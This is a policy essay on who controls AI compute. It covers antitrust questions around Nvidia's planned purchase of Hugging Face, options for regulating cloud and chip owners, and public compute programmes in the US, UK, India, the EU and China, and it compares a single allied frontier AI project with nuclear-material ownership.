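Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open-weight models. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, and it expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models.

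Stan, citing Reuters, writes that the Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt competitors. *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not those questions.

Nvidia and Hugging Face have different main businesses, so the usual concentration index is of little use in judging the deal. The danger is that Nvidia could make open models run best on its own chips, for instance by delaying support for new AMD or Google chips. It might also learn early which models companies were adopting, and therefore what hardware they would need.

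Huang promises that users won't need Nvidia chips and that the site will keep supporting other makers' hardware. Nvidia could keep that promise and still support its own chips first. The Justice Department could sue to block the purchase, or ask for a more precise, binding promise as a condition of settling the case.

### Rules set in advance

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, because the chain from chips to clouds to models stays much the same while the models improve. They also argue that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves, and the Groq case supports this. Their proposals include equal treatment of customers, price regulation and structural separation,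 which governments have long applied to railways, telephones and power companies.

#### A duty to serve

A large cloud company with a duty to serve would have to publish its terms and accept any customer that met them, at the same price for the same service. SpaceX could no longer drop Anthropic just because Musk had changed his mind. The law would need an exception for dangerous customers, since know-your-customer rules are useless if cloud companies can't refuse anyone.

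Equal terms don't keep prices down. If Google charged everyone $10 per chip-hour, including DeepMind, DeepMind's payments would stay inside the parent company, while a competitor would really lose the money. A regulator would therefore have to cap the price. Electricity regulators usually start from the owner's costs:

**allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × capital invested)**

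A regulator setting the hourly price of an H100 that cost $34,000 might spread this cost over five years, allow a 10% return on the average value of $17,000, and add $1,000 a year for electricity. The owner could then collect about $9,500 a year, or $1.08 an hour if the chip never sits idle. Spreading the cost over three years instead would raise the price to $1.60 an hour. Neither figure includes the building, network or staff. Owners would argue for the shorter period, and the regulator would have little evidence against them because nobody knows how long today's chips will stay useful.

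A price below the market rate would make the queue longer, so the regulator would also have to decide who goes first. Serving customers in order of arrival favours companies that can place huge orders years ahead. If every customer gets the same fraction of its order, they will all order more than they need. A developer that gets only two-thirds of the chips it needs would take 135 days to finish the illustrative 90-day run. An auction avoids both problems but puts the richest developers back at the front. Under any of these rules, a university with no cloud budget would still get no compute.

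#### Separating clouds from models

Separating cloud businesses from model developers would remove a cloud company's reason to favour its own models. In 1906, Congress similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced, partly to protect independent coal mines. Under an equivalent rule, Google would have to give up either DeepMind or its cloud business. Congress would also have to decide whether Amazon could keep its stake in Anthropic.

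The market would still set prices, and owners could still serve the highest bidder first. At $2 an hour, an independent DeepMind would pay about $28 billion a year to rent the 1.58 million H100-equivalents it probably used at the end of 2025. It would be as exposed to its suppliers as Anthropic is. SpaceX might prefer to keep all its chips for Grok instead of renting them out, which would leave fewer for everyone else.

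Separation can even raise prices. Akimitsu cites a 1950 result by the economist Joseph Spengler on chains of monopolies. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and customers would take 100 units for free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A single monopolist earns most by charging $50 and selling 50 units. If one monopolist supplies another, the supplier charges $50, the reseller charges $75, and customers buy 25 units. Clouds and model developers both face competitors, so the real effect would be smaller.

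#### A cap on chip holdings

Limits on radio spectrum could be a model for a cap on compute ownership. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission limited each mobile operator to 45 of the 180 megahertz available in an area, a quarter of the total. It dropped the cap in 2003 and began to judge large holdings case by case.

A cap of 20% of the world's AI compute would put Google about 1 million H100-equivalents over the limit, but it might not have to sell any. If the world's stock grew from 20 million to 50 million in a year, Google could double its holdings to 10 million and be within the cap.

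Under a cap on chips, Nvidia would still set its own prices and decide which of the remaining buyers to supply first. Spectrum is easier to cap than chips because the government issues the licences and knows who holds them. A cap on chips would require a register, and if it applied only to owners, it would miss OpenAI, which rents nearly all its chips.

#### Priority for some buyers

Governments can also give some buyers priority. The GAIN AI Act, which the US Senate passed in October 2025 as part of a defence bill, would have given American buyers a chance to buy advanced chips before makers could sell them to China. Congress left it out of the final bill. Sellers would still have set the price, so priority would have done little for a start-up that couldn't afford the chips.

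During the gas shortages of the 1970s, the US Federal Power Commission ranked users by need, with homes first and large boilers that could burn other fuels near the end. Officials could rank uses of compute too, perhaps with hospitals and safety research first. This would be harder than telling a home from a boiler, because nearly every AI developer could describe some of its training as safety research.

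### Is there enough competition already?

The owners can point out that none of them has much more than a quarter of the world's AI compute, and that competitors rent compute to one another, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google. Their size also lowers their costs. Smaller firms can sometimes catch up with fewer chips. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how China's DeepSeek matched American giants with "a fraction of the resources".

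Falling prices used to support the owners' case as well. Many customers paid more than $4 an hour for an H100 in 2023, over twice the price of a one-year contract in October 2025. But the contract price rose 38% by March 2026, and newer chips weren't clearly cheaper for the same amount of computing. Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November and does about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so it cost roughly $3 per H100-equivalent. That comparison is rough because the contracts differ and the B300 has more memory. The price of computing has fallen a lot over ten years, but renters did not see it fall in early 2026.

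Even small competing sellers raise prices in a shortage, so higher rents don't prove that the owners have too much power. It would be better evidence if owners left chips idle or delayed construction to keep rents high. But Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to invest even more in 2027 than in 2026.

The case against Nvidia is stronger. In the quarter to July 2026, it made an operating profit of $63.7 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion, a margin of about 66%. A company can earn that much because its product is better, because competitors can't get enough memory and packaging, or because it shuts competitors out. Only the last is illegal, and the authorities have not yet shown that Nvidia does it. A duty on Nvidia to sell on equal terms would address a far more concentrated market than a duty on cloud providers, but officials would still have to set the price and decide the order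 in which buyers get chips.

By Marciniak's test, private control becomes dangerous when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions, and have nowhere to appeal. A small developer that depends on one cloud could meet all four conditions. Anthropic has much less need for the protection of a legal duty to serve, because it has several suppliers and detailed contracts.

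### Can companies agree to slow down?

More competition could make AI development less safe. A developer that expects a competitor to release a model first has a reason to cut testing short, and rules that give more companies access to chips could create more such competitors. In a shortage, however, a cap or a duty to serve would divide the chips among more companies, so the largest training runs might shrink. Nobody has measured which effect would be greater.

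Competition law also makes it risky for companies to slow down together. If the leading developers agreed not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, they would be competitors agreeing to limit what they produce, which the Sherman Act of 1890 generally forbids. Cloud companies that jointly refused to host training runs above that limit would take a similar risk.

Safety is a weak defence under competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low bids led to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

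On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

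The suit looks weak on the public facts. Executives who say similar things may hold the same opinion, and American law largely protects companies that ask the government for regulation, even if they would profit from it. OpenAI's largest known training run also dates from that month. But a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damages, so even a weak suit may discourage developers from discussing a pause.

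The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 doesn't by itself exempt the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, despite their argument that federal officials had known and approved.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts what the government should do. Most who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Their caution makes sense, because companies that meet privately to discuss safety could also discuss prices. The Justice Department and the FTC issued similar guidance in 2014, when they said that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks. But guidance describes only how the agencies will act, so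 it wouldn't stop customers from suing.

The Defense Production Act contains a narrower exemption. It lets the government approve a voluntary agreement between competitors, supervise their meetings, and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress wrote the provision for national defence, so an agreement to slow training might not qualify. A law that directly limited training runs would avoid the antitrust problem, because each company could comply without making an agreement with its competitors.

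## Would publicly owned compute change who decides?

Regulation leaves AI chips privately owned, but a government can also buy its own or pay for time on someone else's. Many governments do so on a small scale, and the body that owns the chips is often not the one that runs them or chooses the projects.

| Form | Who holds title | Who chooses the projects | Who maintains the system |
|---|---|---|---|
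| Grants of time on existing machines | Companies, universities and other agencies | The agency that awards the grants | Each machine's owner |
| Publicly owned machine | A government body or public university | A research agency, usually with outside reviewers | A university or national laboratory, with the manufacturer's help |
| Public-private partnership | Usually a private consortium | The consortium, except for the time that the state buys | The consortium |
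| Commons | The members, or a host that lends them a machine | The users, under rules they can change | The host |
| State control of frontier training | The state, or companies under its orders | The government | Often a contractor |

### How large are the public programmes?

By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The public programmes are much smaller:

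| Programme | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | 3,800–5,000 | 0.2–0.3% | 2024 figure; most of it was due to retire that October |
| UK AI Research Resource | 6,300, or about 10,700 with a planned upgrade | 0.4–0.6% | Running |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 1.4% | Running |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 | 2.2% | Running, on private companies' chips |
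| Argonne National Laboratory, US | About 250,000 | 14% | Announced; first phase due in 2026 |
| EU gigafactories, first phase | At least 220,000 | 13% | Bidding |
| EU gigafactories, full size | At least 600,000 | 34% | Depends on future budgets |
| CalCompute, California | 0 | 0% | Planning |

The Indian figure is based on one H100 per chip, which probably overstates India's capacity. The Argonne figure is based on the 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*, at about 2.5 H100s each. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) notes that national machines are easy to count exactly, while outsiders have to estimate private fleets.

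### Time on other people's chips

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on machines that federal laboratories, universities and companies already own. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*).

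In 2024 CSET estimated that the NAIRR pilot's capacity was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, or about 3,800 at the speed of the standard H100. Summit, an Energy Department supercomputer, supplied 87.5% of it and was due to retire that October, on a schedule NSF had no say over. Without Summit, the original machines equalled about 500 to 600 H100s. CSET also calculated that the time NAIRR had allocated to AI projects amounted to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at full speed. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 290 times as much.

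Companies donate much of the rest. The personal site veda.ng, citing NSF, puts private gifts at about $100 million over two years, including $30 million from Nvidia in compute and software and $20 million from Microsoft in cloud credits. If all of that had been H100 time at $2 an hour, it would have kept about 2,900 of the chips running for those two years. The real number is lower because some gifts were software or access to models.

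In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money pays for running the programme, not for chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF can choose which researchers get computing resources, but it can only offer them what donors and other agencies provide. Allen and Taufer ask whether the permanent NAIRR will reach researchers at poorer institutions, who may not know how to use such machines.

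India instead subsidizes the rental of privately owned GPUs. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion), private companies have made 38,231 GPUs available at about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. Start-ups, researchers and government bodies apply through a portal, and officials review large requests more closely. Of the first 190 projects, 78 went to government entities, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

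*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 237 projects and about 9.3 million GPU-hours by August 2026. Those hours would occupy about 1,060 GPUs for a year, or less than 3% of the advertised total. The companies that own the other chips can seek other customers, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that they are likely to do so.

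Users have also complained about the terms. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), a consultant says a seven-day cap on leases creates "real operational risk" even for fine-tuning. The illustrative 90-day training run from the first section would require 13 consecutive leases. The subsidy makes chips cheaper, but it doesn't give a developer the long, uninterrupted use that Anthropic gets from its cloud contracts.

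### Machines that governments pay for

Britain has bought machines of its own. Isambard-AI, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied and the University of Bristol operates, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. The government is spending £36 million to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold, according to the University of Cambridge, and has promised £1 billion to expand national capacity twentyfold in five years. That would raise national capacity from the present 6,300 H100-equivalents to about 126,000, or 7% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

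British researchers get the computing time free. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a route whose smallest awards are for up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. That is enough to run fewer than five GPUs continuously, about as many as a typical academic already has. The largest awards are for about a million GPU-hours, enough for 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training at 40% utilisation. Training Astra took about 650 times as much, but an award of that size could still support a serious study of a medium-sized model, which few university departments could afford.

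Britain chooses the projects in more than one way. On one route for larger projects, two outside experts review each application, according to Startup Mag. Other calls are limited to the government's priority areas for AI in science. A £500 million government investment fund also gives up to a million GPU-hours to each company it invests in, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A start-up that wins investment from the fund can therefore get as much computing time as a scientist whose application passes review.

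Public ownership also exposes compute to changes of government and spending reviews, while private developers risk being outbid for chips. In August 2024 a new British government dropped its predecessor's plan for an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, then revived the project the following June with up to £750 million.

California has a plan for a state-owned cloud platform, CalCompute, but no chips for it yet. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, set up a consortium to design the platform, which the University of California would host if possible. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would then have to fund the platform.

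### Europe's gigafactories

The EU plans up to seven "AI gigafactories" for about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). The EU itself has committed only about €1 billion so far, and most of the public money depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

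Under the *Tender Specifications* (2026) of EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, industry-led consortia pay for, build and run the sites, and the public would not own them. EuroHPC JU and national governments act as an "anchor customer", buying computing time in instalments over about five years. The EU's payments can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them.

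The contract terms allow a rough estimate of the public's share. In the first phase, the EU and member states would pay at least €2 billion over five years for time at all seven sites, or €400 million a year. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour:

**€400 million ÷ (€2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 23,000 chips**

The sites must have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents between them, so the public would get about a tenth, equal to about 1.3% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The true share could be lower because the governments are also buying software and support, which cost more than bare chips.

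Even that tenth may be hard to use for a large model. If a government wants many chips at once for a big training run, the consortium only has to provide them "on a best-efforts basis". One large gigafactory at its full planned size of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about nine months for a run like Astra's, while turning away all its other customers.

A Public Governance Body must approve both major changes in a site's ownership and access by foreign entities that might threaten European security, but it doesn't decide what ordinary customers train. American hyperscalers may rent capacity and run their own services on it without meeting all the rules on European control, though the site must still screen their users.

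Before the tender, the European AI Forum pressed for European control in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). It spoke for more than 3,000 European AI companies, which would gain if American competitors were kept out. The final rules are a compromise that requires a European-controlled organisation to lead each bid but lets a site depend on American customers to stay in business.

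Bids for the three large sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the four medium ones to February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures. The winners then have up to 18 months to open their sites, so few are likely to be running before late 2028.

### China's state-directed data centres

China has gone further in telling companies where to build. A national plan from 2022, "East Data, West Computing", steers data centres towards eight hubs, several in western regions with cheap electricity. State-owned telecoms companies and local governments own many of the sites, and some cities give small companies vouchers for computing time.

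There is no reliable estimate of how many AI chips the Chinese state owns. Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, probably had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. The state's share is therefore almost certainly smaller than OpenAI's compute.

Much of the capacity has also stood idle. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese data centres were running at only 20–30% of capacity and that officials planned a national network to sell the surplus. Local officials had reasons to build that had little to do with developers' needs. China's leading models still come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which choose their own training runs.

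### Could the users govern it themselves?

Garrido-Merchán argues for a commons, in which the people who depend on a resource make the rules together. The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. Those that lasted tended to share eight features, including clear limits on who may use the resource, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that grow with the offence. In a commons, unlike a company or a ministry, most of the people affected by the rules can help change them.

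Compute fits parts of Ostrom's model of a commons well, because two people can't use the same chip-hour and the host can easily lock out anyone who breaks the rules. But the communities she studied asked members to contribute labour or money in proportion to what they took, and few researchers could contribute their share of a large cluster. A compute commons will therefore usually depend on funding from a government or company, which can withdraw it.

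Garrido-Merchán counts NAIRR and EuroHPC as examples of pooled compute, but neither is much of a commons by Ostrom's standard, because neither gives its users a vote. NAIRR's users will have a forum and ways to give feedback, but NSF keeps the decisions. EuroHPC's governing board represents governments and the European Commission. Both programmes could easily give users more say. Committees of astronomers, for instance, already allocate time on large telescopes.

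### One project instead of many

None of these programmes would stop private companies from training the largest models. Other proposals would move that work into a single project under government control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. The partners would pool money and chips, start with a pilot project, and gradually bring all frontier training into one heavily guarded facility. Companies would share the profits. The US government would make the final decisions after consulting its allies.

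Belfield ranks this plan against private projects and a purely American project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It comes second for security, behind the American project, and last for feasibility. If all seven count equally, the private and American projects tie. These ranks are one researcher's judgement, which Belfield presents as a contribution to a debate.

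Security is probably the best argument for a single project. Governments can vet staff and guard buildings in ways that companies can't, and Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company could reliably defend against criminal gangs or disloyal employees. But a single site gives spies a single target, and one design mistake could affect every frontier model.

The argument about racing is weaker. A merged project would end the competition between American companies, and if it had a long lead, it would have time to test its models properly. But China might respond by speeding up. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit, made this objection in 2024 and added that several competing companies limit one another's power. A single project would put the most capable models under one chain of command, and Belfield accepts that a national project could be used to undermine democracy.

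Allied membership would make the project more legitimate, but less than it seems to. Allies could object and withdraw, so officials would have to explain themselves more than officials did in the secret Manhattan Project. But French voters would have no vote on decisions made in Washington, and most of the world's people would have no government in the project.

The project could also be slow. One of Belfield's models is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and which became notorious for delays and rising costs.

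The financial argument for a single project has weakened. Belfield expected frontier clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, a "betting the company" investment even for the largest firms. The five largest hyperscalers together now invest that much every year. Governments that want a single project will have to justify it on grounds of security or legitimacy, because the companies can raise the money without them.

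Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely. Buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring years of lawsuits. A government could instead buy just the chips. The five hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100-equivalents would cost about $480 billion at the H100's release price, though newer chips provide the same computing power for less. The government would then need people to run them. In 2023, OpenAI's board had legal authority over the company but little power to use it once nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

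### The nuclear precedent

The United States has put a strategic material under government ownership before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian commission the owner of all the country's fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. A 1954 law let companies own reactors, but they had to lease the fuel from the government. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964.

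That transfer had a limited effect. Owners still needed a licence to hold the material. The government also kept the country's only large enrichment plants into the 1990s, so utilities that owned their uranium had to pay the government to enrich it. Even when the state owned everything, companies did much of the work. Union Carbide ran the plants at Oak Ridge, and General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford.

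Like nuclear material, AI chips have civilian and military uses and are made in large plants that are hard to hide. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Belfield finds that goods under nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. A state could lease chips and license their users, much as the United States did with reactor fuel from 1954 to 1964.

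The comparison fails on several points that matter for ownership:

- In 1946 the government already owned nearly all the material, because it had paid for making it. Private companies own most AI chips today.
- Inspectors can weigh uranium. A thief can copy a trained model and leave the original in place, and owning the chips doesn't help the state get the copy back.
- Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, while a chip may be outdated in five. The state would have to keep buying.
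- The United States could make nuclear material by itself, but its most advanced chips depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

The 1946 law also shows a risk for a project shared among allies. Its secrecy rules cut Britain off from American nuclear information, even though Britain had sent scientists to the wartime programme. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

### Does title bring control?

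A government that owns its chips still depends on the company that designed them. Nvidia's GPUs accept only low-level software digitally signed by Nvidia, so a public owner can't replace it with its own. Most AI programs also rely on Nvidia's programming tools. If Nvidia withdrew support, the chips would keep working for a while, but the owner would get no security fixes and would struggle to find spare parts or expand.

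The EU's tender deals with only part of this problem. Bidders are expected to have a European-controlled software system running within four years of opening, but European chips are optional. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure American hardware, according to CDE Almería. American export law applies to those chips whoever owns them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip sales to 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, but the Trump administration dropped it.

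Public bodies don't necessarily choose projects more openly or independently than companies do. The US Energy Department lists the projects on its largest machines. But in the spring of 2025 NSF, the agency that runs NAIRR, cancelled more than a thousand research grants that no longer matched the administration's priorities, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Outside experts had reviewed those projects before NSF approved them. Researchers whose work annoys either the government or a company may be safer using chips owned by the other.

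Governments can also get some control over chips without owning them. A contract could guarantee safety researchers 20,000 chips for three months each year and make the owner pay a penalty if it gave those chips to someone else. The gigafactory tender could have included such a guarantee for large public training runs, but it requires only best efforts.
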